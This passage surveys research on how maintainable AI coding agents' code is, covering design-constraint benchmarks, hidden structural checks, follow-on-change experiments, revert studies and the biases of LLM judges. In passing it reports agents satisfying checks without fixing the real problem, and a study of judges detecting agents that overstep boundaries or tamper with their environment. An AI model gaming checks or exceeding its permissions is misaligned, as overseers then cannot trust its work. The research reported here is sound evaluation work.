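A language model first read each review thread six comments at a time and extracted design suggestions with their reasons, ignoring procedural requests. The tool then compared the code before and after the discussion to check whether the developers had adopted each suggestion. Next, it grouped similar suggestions from different pull requests and merged them into constraints. Each constraint describes a design problem, one or more ways to handle it, and when each one applies, with examples from the code.

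This produced 10,885 constraints, and two experienced developers judged 90.4% of a sample valid. It was harder to work out which constraints were relevant to which issue. A constraint was automatically linked to an issue if it came from the pull request that resolved the issue or if it resembled the change. Annotators then rejected about 27% of these links, which left the 1,787 constraints over 495 issues in the benchmark.

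An agent running Gemini 3 Pro passed the tests on 77% of the issues drawn from SWE-bench Verified. As judged by the benchmark's three models, it satisfied every applicable constraint on only 43% of the issues and violated at least one on 36%. No constraint applied to its patch on the remaining 21%.

When Yu and colleagues gave agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches, violations fell only slightly, and every model except GPT-5 then passed fewer tests. One agent was told to use a library's existing minimum and maximum functions. Its revised patch used them, but not as its main approach, and in some cases it still ran its own version of the same logic.

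A team could turn some of these constraints into ordinary checks. For example, one Django constraint requires the function `lock()` to catch only `BlockingIOError`, a specific kind of `OSError`. An agent's patch caught every `OSError`, which could hide unrelated failures. A short linter rule could prevent a repeat. The constraint about `distinct()` is harder to automate because the right use of the call depends on the query and the database.

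Switching models may expose a team to different mistakes. On the harder part of the benchmark, four models violated 377 different constraints between them, but only 35 of these were violated by all four.

The results may also be a little unfair to the agents. Some constraints come from the review of the pull request that resolved the issue, so a reviewer may have first stated the rule after seeing a patch. An agent that breaks such a rule has failed to predict what reviewers would want, rather than ignored a rule the project had already recorded.

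### Hidden structural checks, and good designs they might reject

Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem in Needle in the Repo by writing the code, the tasks and the rules themselves. The benchmark has 21 probes, each a small C++ repository designed to test one aspect of maintainability. The model gets an ordinary request that doesn't mention design. Hidden tests check the behaviour, and a hidden structural check looks for the shortcuts the researchers expected. In 11 probes, the requests arrive in several steps, each building on the model's earlier code.

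The study tested 23 configurations, of which 11 were agents and 12 were models called directly. On average they solved 36.2% of the 21 probes. The best two, agents running GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, each solved 12. The average was 53.5% on single-step probes but 20.6% on those with several steps. The hardest area was dependency control, which means avoiding unnecessary links between modules, with only 2 of 46 attempts (4.3%) succeeding.

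A lot of the code behind these low scores didn't work. The agents could read files but couldn't compile or run anything, and about half of all outcomes failed the tests or didn't build. On the dependency probes, a typical failure was a half-finished reorganisation that broke the code. The newest models in the study were also from early 2026, and agents that can run their code would probably do better.

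The best evidence about design is that 64 of the 483 outcomes (13.3%) passed every test and failed only the structural check. That is 27% of the outcomes that passed the tests, but this share is uncertain. The study's table of results by probe adds up to only 32 such outcomes, which would make the share 15%.

Whether those outcomes were really badly designed depends on the checks. In the `add` probe, the check requires one generic function and allows at most one version written for a specific type. Most configurations failed because they wrote a separate version for each type. The following made-up solution would fail too, at least as Zhu and colleagues describe the check:

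```cpp
template <typename T>
T sum(T a, T b) { return a + b; }

int add(int a, int b) { return sum(a, b); }
float add(float a, float b) { return sum(a, b); }
double add(double a, double b) { return sum(a, b); }
long long add(long long a, long long b) { return sum(a, b); }
```

The calculation is in one place, so changing it means editing only `sum`. The four short functions control which types other code can pass to `add`. A fully generic `add` would also accept two pieces of text and join them, which a team might not want. With the short functions, though, each new type needs another line, and the task had already required new types several times. A reviewer could reasonably prefer either version.

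Other checks depend on particular words in the code. One probe tests whether the model reuses an existing filter parser, and part of its check searches for `std::stoi`, a standard C++ function that turns text into a number. A duplicate parser that used a different function could pass that part. Zhu and colleagues tried each check on good solutions, expected shortcuts and near misses before using it, which should have removed the worst errors. But they don't report asking independent developers to review the solutions that the checks rejected.

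A team that writes its own checks has to decide how strict to make them. Sharma prefers strict checks, arguing that a developer can add an exception after a false alarm, whereas missed violations build up. For example, an instruction to use the package manager pnpm blocks three rival tools everywhere in the project. Strictness works well here because an unnecessary block is obvious and easy to lift. It is riskier for design rules, because an agent that can't get a good design past the check may replace it with a worse one without anyone noticing.

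### Rules that nobody has written yet

After the refund bug, the shop could add a check that bans `quantize` everywhere except in `round_money`. It would take a few minutes to write and would have caught `refund_for`. It would miss a copy of the rounding logic that used Python's built-in `round`, and banning that too would block many legitimate uses. An agent could also satisfy the check without fixing the problem, for example by writing its own rounding function.

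The larger difficulty is that the shop had little reason to write this check until the bug had cost it money. Teams can anticipate some rules by following Parnas's advice to list the decisions likely to change, and rounding might well have been on such a list. But a team can list only what it can imagine, and agents can make design mistakes that nobody on the team has seen before. *Harness Engineering*, published on Martin Fowler's website as a commentary on OpenAI's account, similarly describes such systems as attempts to make developers' experience explicit, which "can only go so far".

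A rule written after a mistake may also be too narrow to prevent the next one. After an agent added the separate "refunded" field, the shop could require approval for new fields on orders, but that wouldn't stop another agent from keeping a list of refunded orders in a different module.

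## Testing maintainability by making the next change

A team can test maintainability by asking a person or an agent to make a further change to the code and observing how difficult it is. This can show whether a design fault makes the code harder to change, even if the team hasn't named the fault. It measures maintainability more directly than a metric or a rule does.

One trial proves little, since the follow-on change may fail just because it is hard. A fair comparison needs two versions of the earlier code that behave alike, with everything else kept the same. At the shop, one version of `refund_for` could call `round_money` while the other does its own rounding. Suppose several fresh agents start from each version, get the same request to round all prices to the nearest five cents, and are graded with the same tests. A consistent difference in success would then have to come from the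 starting code.

### Splitting a benchmark task in two

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built hundreds of such comparisons out of existing benchmarks. Their framework, CodeThread, starts from a single issue in SWE-bench or a similar benchmark. One task becomes two in four steps:

1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions that the task concerns and keep their signatures, which give each function's name and inputs.
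2. A language model describes what the missing code did, and a coding agent writes it again from the description. The project's original code serves as the human version.
3. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes every test that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the unresolved issue.
4. An agent running the same model then tries to resolve the original issue twice, once starting from the human version (human-then-agent) and once from the agent's version (agent-then-agent).

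The study drew on 1,377 tasks in ten programming languages and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, with one attempt per condition. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of issues resolved when the agent built on agent code instead of human code. It covers the 406 tasks that remained for all four models after filtering. The last row is calculated from the published rates.

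| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All 406 tasks | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Twelve of the sixteen combinations show a drop. Many of these differences amount to very few tasks. Claude's gain on FeatBench is one task out of 16, and GPT-5's loss there is two. GLM's 13.1-point drop on SWE-bench Pro is more reliable, at 34 tasks out of 259. The average drop across all models and tasks is about 5.5 points, although GPT-5 resolved the same number of issues on agent code as on human code. Refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing what it does, had the largest average drop (8.2 points), and bug fixes had the smallest (4.1).

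The filter in the third step makes the comparison possible, but it also affects the result. On SWE-bench Verified, the results cover only 186 to 233 of the 441 suitable tasks, depending on the model. The filter makes the agents look better by dropping code that broke existing behaviour. It also drops agent code that happened to resolve the issue already, which makes them look worse, because an agent that correctly rewrites a buggy function has arguably improved on the original.

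The human version may also have an advantage unrelated to maintainability. The projects are public, so a model may have seen both the original code and its eventual fix during training. The descriptions also listed edge cases and even implementation steps, which left the agents few design decisions to make. The gap therefore reflects details inside functions more than architecture.

### Looking for the cause

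In 454 cases, the two attempts ended differently. The agent succeeded only on human code in 64.3% of them and only on agent code in 35.7%. Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 405 of these cases that had complete data. This method estimates how each of several features shifts the odds of one outcome against another.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Among cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, the odds that it was the one built on the human version were 1.83 times as high when the agent's first patch had altered how the code validated inputs or handled errors. For example, if human code won 60% of these cases without such an alteration, its odds would be 60 / 40, or 1.5. With the alteration, the odds would be 1.5 × 1.83, or about 2.75, which is a chance of 73%. This odds ratio doesn't mean that altered error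 handling makes failure 1.83 times as likely, because it leaves out the cases where both attempts succeeded or both failed.

A typical alteration is like the one in `refund_for`, where the original code raises an error if an attribute is missing, but the agent's version substitutes `None` and continues. A language model labelled these alterations. A person who saw its labels and reasoning confirmed 48 of 50, and a different model's labels gave an odds ratio of 1.70.

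Structural metrics of the first patch showed no clear association with the outcome. The odds ratios for cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and line count all lay between 0.92 and 1.03, though the confidence interval for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61, so a moderate effect remains possible. Human code was also more likely to win on easier tasks and when the agent's second patch added more lines to agent code than to human code.

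All twelve features together predict little. Their McFadden's R², a measure of fit that is 0 if the features don't help and 1 if they predict every case perfectly, was 0.069. Chance may be part of the reason, since an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next when starting from identical code, and each condition had only one attempt. A language model that traced individual failures attributed 20.6% of them to a difference remaining from the agent's first patch, and most of the gap still has no known cause.

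### Awkward code or broken code?

A second patch can fail because the first was hard to build on or because the first was wrong. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, set out to separate these causes. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes in each sequence twice, starting once from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own.

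Across 1,996 pairs, agents resolved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when building on their own work, close to the average in CodeThread. But two-thirds of the codebases the agents produced already failed tests for an earlier change. In one sequence, an agent split a file into lines incorrectly, then reused its faulty logic for the next task and failed again. The same agent had solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

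The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests and the next task wasn't already solved. In these cases, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1. The interval rules out an average loss of more than about half a point on this kind of task.

CodeThread's first patches had also passed the existing tests, yet agents still did worse when building on them. Task size may explain the difference. Half of the projects used by Pan and colleagues had fewer than 1,750 lines of Python, and the developers' patches changed a median of 17 lines, which leaves little room for bad design. Pan and colleagues also checked each earlier change with tests for its required behaviour, while CodeThread relied on whatever tests the projects had, and ordinary test suites are weakest on error handling. Some of what CodeThread measured as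 poor maintainability may therefore be small bugs that no test had caught. Those bugs would still cause problems for a team, but better tests would take less work than making the code more maintainable.

### Longer sequences

A bad design may not do much harm over only one or two follow-on changes. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them repeatedly. Each of the 36 problems has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, including the first version, for a total of 196. One problem asks for a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have much to redo.

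The instructions describe only what the program must do, the agent can't see the tests, and it starts each checkpoint with its earlier code but no memory of writing it. None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed the tests for the newest features at 28.1% of checkpoints, so at nearly half of those its code failed a test from an earlier checkpoint.

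Orlanski and colleagues also tracked whether complexity was collecting in a few large functions, which they call structural erosion:

complexity mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass in functions with cyclomatic complexity above 10 / total mass

For example, a function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20 has a mass of 200. Ten functions, each with 10 lines and a complexity of 2, have a combined mass of 63. A program made up of these eleven functions has an erosion of 200 / 263, or 76%.

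Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and the share of duplicated or needlessly wordy lines rose in 75.5%. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, with nearly identical branches for seven command-line options. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last.

Telling agents to avoid wordy and over-engineered code made their initial code cleaner. With GPT-5.5, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But quality then generally declined at about the same pace as without the instruction, and the share of checkpoints with all tests passing fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

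The benchmark has no human-written versions of its programs, so it can't show how much the agents' own code contributed to later failures. Later checkpoints also have more old behaviour to preserve and may require harder features, which could also cause failures. The researchers compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects and found average erosion of 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the projects. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' code as per sampled commit in the human projects. But these rates are hard to compare, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while a commit may change a few lines in a large one.

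*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from established projects instead. Each of its 100 tasks uses two versions of a Python project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart, and agents have to bring the older version up to the newer one. An architect agent examines which of the newer version's tests fail and writes up to five requirements, which a programmer agent implements. The tests then run again, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. A later release, described in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), has 226 tasks.

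After each round, the code gets a score *a*, which is 0 if it passes as many tests as at the start and 1 if it passes as many as the developers' newer version. It is negative if the agents have lost ground. The overall result, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ aᵢ / Σ γⁱ

When γ is above 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose one pair of agents scores 0.6 in each of three rounds and another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With γ = 1, both average 0.6. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, and the second pair's average rises to 0.73. Chen and colleagues reason that maintainable code leads to higher scores in later rounds. It may, but a pair that starts slowly and then improves steadily produces the same pattern, however maintainable its code is.

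The results on regressions, meaning tests that used to pass and now fail, are easier to interpret. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided them in more than half. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer models scored higher within every provider's line, so current ones probably do better.

Both benchmarks show that agents struggle to keep software working through many changes, which matters to anyone who leaves agents in charge of it. Unlike CodeThread, neither benchmark varies the earlier code while holding the next task fixed, so they can't show how much of the struggle is due to bad design.

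### When people make the next change

The evidence from human maintainers is more reassuring, though less precise. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java website for finding recipes, with or without AI assistants. The researchers then randomly assigned each working solution to new developers, who extended it without AI.

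The 40 developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the 35 who inherited unassisted code took 173. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the group with AI-assisted code. Code Health scores were nearly the same, at 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10.

The experiment doesn't rule out a slowdown of 38 minutes, which would be more than a fifth of the working time and enough for a team to care about. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase and got 75. Nearly half of all participants didn't finish in one sitting, and the analysis mostly relied on their own estimates of how long they had worked. Borg's tie to CodeScene is a concern here too, but the researchers registered their plan in advance.

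The result seems to contradict CodeThread's, and the two studies differ in almost every respect:

- **Author.** In the experiment, developers used tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT in late 2024 and decided what to keep. None handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. In CodeThread, agents worked alone.
- **Task.** The website began with about 2,500 lines of code, and the second feature, searching by cost, closely resembled the first. Some participants found it trivial. CodeThread's largest drop came from SWE-bench Pro, where a follow-on change touched five files on average.
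- **Maintainer.** People made the later change in the experiment, whereas agents made it in CodeThread. A person who sees an odd `None` may wonder about it and fix it in passing.

The results may not really differ, though any of these could explain it if they do. A gap of five or six percentage points in success is small, and a study of 75 people was too small to detect a penalty of similar size. Borg and colleagues also handed on only solutions that passed the acceptance tests, and Pan and colleagues found no penalty for agents in that situation either. The presence of a human reviewer is probably the difference most worth testing, because it is the one a team can control. Testing it would require people to extend code that agents wrote alone, a condition Patel and colleagues left out because of the number of developers they would have had to recruit.

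### What happens to agent code after the merge

Real projects make follow-on changes all the time, so researchers can also look at what became of merged code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from five agents and from people, opened between December 2024 and July 2025, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The study counted reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change:

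| Author | Share reverted within 90 days | Difference from humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 11.5% | |
| Codex | 6.1% | Significantly lower |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | Not significant |
| Cursor | 11.4% | Not significant |
| Copilot | 12.5% | Not significant |
| Devin | 14.5% | Significantly higher |

The products differ more from each other than agents as a group differ from people. But developers choose which agent gets which job, so Codex's low rate may reflect easier work. Many of the agents' pull requests also came from repositories with no human pull requests in the sample, and projects vary in how readily they revert changes.

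The revert count is rough. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and searched the messages of later commits to that file for mentions of a revert. As described, this method would count reverts of someone else's change to the same file and miss cases where a developer rewrote the code without calling it a revert.

Kraishan also counted later commits to the same file and found a negligible difference between Claude Code and humans. Per 100 changed lines, Claude Code had the lowest median, at 0.5 against 5.3 for humans, but dividing by size favours large pull requests. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, against 52 for humans.

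Other researchers track how long individual lines of code last, and their results conflict. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested whether the conflict comes from the agents or from the methods. They analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways, varying, for example, whether spacing changes counted and whether they compared code only within the same project. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of these analyses than chance would produce. For Devin, the result depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers changed its code sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence, but only 3 did after accounting for lines in the same project tending to change together.

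Even a sound measure of survival would be an ambiguous sign of quality. A line may last because it is correct, because nobody uses the feature, or because developers are afraid to change it. By that measure, the shop's inline rounding would have counted as a success for a full year. A rewrite can also mean that the code was easy to improve.

Later fixes are better evidence, since they at least show that something was wrong. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a comparison in which agents' pull requests were more often followed by a fix within 30 days, and Barnett also found higher odds of a later fix. But fixes usually concern behaviour, so they are better evidence about bugs than about design. It is also hard to tell which commits are fixes. Rahman and colleagues found that keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, while language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed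 with each other.

### Choosing the next change

A team could run its own trial before a merge by having fresh agents attempt a likely follow-on change. This is faster than waiting months for field data, but the team needs a second version of the code for comparison, and somebody has to write the next task and its tests. If agents succeed about half the time, reliably detecting a 5.5 percentage point difference in success rate would also take over a thousand runs on each version. A trial is therefore practical only for detecting a design bad enough to make most attempts fail, or for comparing agents or instructions over many tasks at once.

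The result also depends on which change the team picks. A request to round prices to five cents would expose the second copy of the rounding rule in `refund_for` only if a test compares refunds with payments, and a request to accept gift cards might never touch that code. Benchmarks avoid this problem by using changes that developers later made. A team has to guess, and Parnas's list of decisions likely to change would be a sensible place to start. Trying several different changes would give a fairer picture than trying one.

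Code that is easy for agents to extend may not be easy for people to extend. For example, an agent could probably extend the lookup-table version of `shipping_fee` in seconds and pass every test, while a developer would struggle to follow the result. That may not matter much if agents will do all future maintenance, but in the projects that Rahman and colleagues studied, people still made most of the later changes to agents' code.

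## Language models as judges of code quality

An LLM judge takes much less computation than a trial of the next change, because it reads the code and returns a verdict in a single call. It can also comment on problems that no metric covers, such as misleading names. Judges are fairly reliable at checking code against a written rule, but much less reliable when they have to decide for themselves what good code looks like.

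### Setting up a judge

A judge's prompt contains the code, some instructions and usually a description of the task. Anything left out of the prompt limits which faults the judge can find. A judge given only the diff for `refund_for` can detect that the function returns `None` for a bad discount rate, but not that the shop's other functions raise exceptions. With the whole repository and a search tool, it could find `round_money` if it ran the right search. With past reviews as well, it might find that a maintainer had already objected to inline rounding.

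The team also chooses the form of the judge's answer. A score from 1 to 10 is easy to plot over time, but a 7 has no fixed meaning. Asking the judge to choose between two versions avoids that problem, but it will pick one even if both are bad. A rubric splits the verdict into specific questions, such as "Does this change duplicate an existing function?", and a person can check each answer separately. Most commercial AI reviewers write comments on the pull request and leave the decision to a developer. Some researchers divide the work among several prompts. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) uses 18 judges, each counting the problems in one dimension of quality and giving its reasons.

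### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers usually measure a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts by accuracy, or how often they agree with people's. For scores, they often use correlation, which is 1 when the judge's scores rise exactly in step with people's and 0 when the two are unrelated. Correlation doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. A judge that scores every file two points higher than the experts has a perfect correlation with them, but it would let bad code through if a team used the experts' pass mark.

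Accuracy is misleading when most changes are acceptable. Suppose an expert and a judge review the same 100 changes. Each rejects six, but they have only one rejection in common:

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 89 | 5 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 1 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 changes, yet the judge caught only one of the six that the expert rejected. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

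kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the expert and the judge had each assigned their 94 acceptances and six rejections at random, they would be expected to agree 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 88.7% of the time. They agreed 90% of the time, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A judge that accepted every change would have a higher accuracy, 94%, but a kappa of 0. If the expert and the judge had each rejected half of the changes and still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80.

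The same thing happens in published studies. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two people agreed on 94% of 150 verdicts, but kappa was only 0.72 because both accepted most of the items. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) used judges to detect coding agents overstepping their boundaries. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for violations that involved reading files and −0.01 for tampering with the system environment. Tampering was so rare that a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa down to about zero. A kappa near zero can mean that the sample had too few bad cases to test the judge properly.

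### Checking a stated rule

In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 20 programs from written specifications. Tests can't show whether an agent used a forbidden library or changed a protected file, so the researchers added scripts to catch obvious violations and an LLM judge to catch subtler ones. Several people reviewed the same submissions, and the judge agreed with the majority of these reviewers 85.2% of the time on whether a submission broke an explicit requirement (kappa = 0.71).

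Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 49%, so violations must have made up roughly half of the sample. Violations are probably much rarer in a team's own pull requests. Suppose the judge is right 85.2% of the time on both good and bad changes, and reviews 1,000 changes, of which 50 break a rule. It will catch about 43 of the 50 but also flag about 141 of the 950 good changes, so more than three quarters of its warnings will be false. Accuracy will still be 85.2%, but kappa will fall to 0.31.

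The same models seem to agree more with developers when asked a narrower question. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) had GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro grade machine-written review comments, and measured their agreement with senior developers using weighted kappa, a version of kappa for scales that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Weighted kappa was between 0.55 and 0.60 when the models scored comments for usefulness, relevance and clarity, and between 0.67 and 0.73 when they only had to decide whether a comment identified a particular known defect. The comparison somewhat favours the narrow question, because the developers also graded comments by whether they identified the defect.

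*Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) found a similar spread with the older Llama-3.1-70B. The model's agreement with human raters (kappa) was 0.88 for a review comment's type but 0.64 for its clarity.

Some design questions can also be made narrow. The models that checked patches against SWE-Shield's design constraints only had to apply preferences that reviewers had already stated.

### Judging code without a stated rule

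Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 judges on choices that developers had made between two AI-written alternatives while working. The alternatives were completions of code the developer was typing, edits to existing code, or chat answers, with about 500 pairs of each kind. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which a judge matched the developer, counting only pairs where the judge made the same choice in both orders. Guessing would score 50%.

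| | Completions | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1 | 54.0 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5 | 62.7 | 53.4 | 62.3 |
| Skywork Critic | 63.3 | 56.1 | 61.9 |
| Atla Selene 1 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 67.4 |
| Other people | 83.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 |

The best judge beat guessing by 18 percentage points on completions and by only 6 on edits. The last row shows how often the majority of a group of annotators made the same choice as the developer. It is based on only 30 pairs of each kind, so the 70% for chat could easily be anything from 52% to 83%, and the best judge may be as good as people on chat. On edits, even people matched the developer only two-thirds of the time, so some of the judges' errors are differences in taste. A developer picking one of two completions in the middle of a task also decides much more quickly than an expert assessing maintainability.

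To find out where the judges differed from developers, Mittal and colleagues had a model mark which alternative in each pair did better on a list of criteria. They then fitted a regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, and compared the weights. In completions and edits, the judges put less weight than developers on code being explicit and clear. In completions, they also put more weight on whether the code did the job. In one pair of completions for a problem about stock prices, the developer chose the version that spelled out the starting case, but five of the eight judges with a consistent verdict chose the more compact one. This matters for a team that wants a judge to protect readability, since tests already cover whether the code does the job.

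To judge whether code is correct, a model has to think of every way the code could be wrong, even though the question sounds more objective. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions from a description of what each should do. The researchers compared the verdicts with test results, after removing problems whose tests an empty or dummy function could pass. GPT-4-turbo did best overall, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It accepted half of the faulty Java functions and rejected 54% of the working Python ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also reports that models systematically overcorrect and reject working code when judging whether it meets its requirements.

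The eight models are now old, and stronger ones should do better. Still, given the reversal between Java and Python, a team can't assume that a judge too lenient on one codebase will be too lenient on the next.

### Order, labels and length

Many verdicts depend on which alternative the model sees first. On the edits in the study by Mittal and colleagues, GPT-5 matched the developer on 53.4% of the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders, but on only 40.8% of all pairs, apparently because inconsistent verdicts counted as errors. If so, GPT-5 was consistent on about three quarters of the pairs. On the rest, its verdict changed with the order or, in some cases, its reply was unusable.

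*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) varied the wording around the code without changing the code itself. Judges were asked to pick the better of two programs, one that passed all its tests and one that failed. In most conditions, the prompt also contained a short note about the programs that had no bearing on which one worked. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on code generation, one of the study's three tasks, for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and a GPT model that the study doesn't identify further. The researchers tested the GPT model only with the correct program first.

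| Note in the prompt | Qwen, correct program first | Qwen, correct program second | GPT, correct program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 44.3 | 80.0 |
| First is confident, second hesitant | 92.6 | 8.4 | 88.9 |
| First is a refined revision, second the draft | 86.9 | 16.8 | 89.2 |
| First is long and detailed, second concise | 30.4 | 72.1 | 70.0 |

Qwen chose whichever program the note about confidence praised. With the note, it seemed to be an excellent judge when the correct program came first, but it found the correct program only 8.4% of the time when that program came second. The GPT model's gains probably also come, at least in part, from following the note.

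Qwen2.5-Coder-3B is a very small model, and the effects on GPT were milder but not negligible. When GPT had to choose between two tests for a program, a note attributing the correct one to "the well-known model" AlphaCode2 cut its accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. The notes also mattered more when the choice was difficult. The note about length lowered GPT's accuracy by about 8 points on the easiest code-generation pairs and 14 on the hardest. Coding agents usually submit pull requests with confident descriptions they wrote themselves, which are much like these notes.

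The evidence on length is mixed. Judges were less favourable to answers labelled "long and detailed", yet the judges in the study by Mittal and colleagues favoured longer explanations in chat, where developers preferred shorter ones. Judges may have learned that people complain about long answers but still favour a long answer when they read one.

### Familiar style and a model's own code

A team that uses the same model to write and judge code will get flattering verdicts if the model favours its own work. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested for this bias using solutions to short Python problems, without telling the judges which model had written each one. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Judging the same pairs, Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's solution 63.4% and 64.2% of the time. Claude chose its own solution about 11 or 12 percentage points more often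 than the other judges did, so most of its apparent bias was a preference they shared.

Claude's preference for its own solutions over DeepSeek's was the only clear case of self-preference in the original code, and the study traced it to surface features such as documentation. Claude's solutions had more documentation than DeepSeek's. Gemini's solutions were also documented, and Claude did not prefer its own to those. When Claude compared Gemini's solutions with DeepSeek's, it favoured documented code more than Gemini and DeepSeek did as judges.

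Hiding the writer's name therefore won't remove the bias, because the style is still visible. A judge that favors comments could also keep approving them in a codebase whose maintainers prefer few, regardless of who wrote the code.

### What developers do with AI reviewers' comments

AI reviewers are already common in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and on the rest, agents wrote 71.6% of the review comments.

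Estimates of how many such comments developers act on vary widely. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python repositories. Developers or other collaborators had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's as resolved, though they can do this without changing the code. The paper also cites an earlier study by Goldman and colleagues in which about 60–70% of model-written comments remained unresolved.

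*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) used a stricter measure in 300 projects. It looked at comments that proposed specific replacement code, and counted a suggestion as adopted only if a later commit brought the same line closer to the suggested code and the change was merged. Developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of 25,673 human ones. That is roughly 14,500 adopted suggestions from each group, but developers also had to deal with about 73,000 AI suggestions they did not adopt, compared with about 11,000 human ones.

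Some of the 73,000 may well have helped. Among unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a reply, 28.7% were wrong, but in 24.0% of cases the developer fixed the problem another way. Adopted AI suggestions made the code slightly longer and more complex on average than adopted human suggestions did. The differences were tiny, at 0.24 added lines per AI suggestion against 0.09 per human one, and they are weak evidence about design.

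Missing context explains many of the rejections. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of AI review comments that developers had replied to but not marked as resolved. In 112 of them, the developer had written the code that way on purpose, in 64 cases because of a project constraint that the reviewer couldn't see. In another case, an AI reviewer commented on a value that might be missing, and the developer replied that the team would rather have a runtime error. The shop has the same convention, and a reviewer unaware of it might have praised `refund_for` for returning `None`.

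Human reviewers often supply knowledge that AI reviewers lack. In the 300 projects, developers adopted 75.8% of the human suggestions that contained project knowledge, such as the new name of a class. AI reviewers rarely made suggestions of this kind. More than 95% of their comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect, whereas people also asked why the code was written the way it was.

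The products differ considerably in what they comment on. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, while Copilot's were spread across functional defects, documentation, alternative approaches and code organisation. A team that installs an AI reviewer to protect its design should check what kinds of comments the product writes, because it may be mostly another bug finder.

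### When the writer and the judge make the same mistakes

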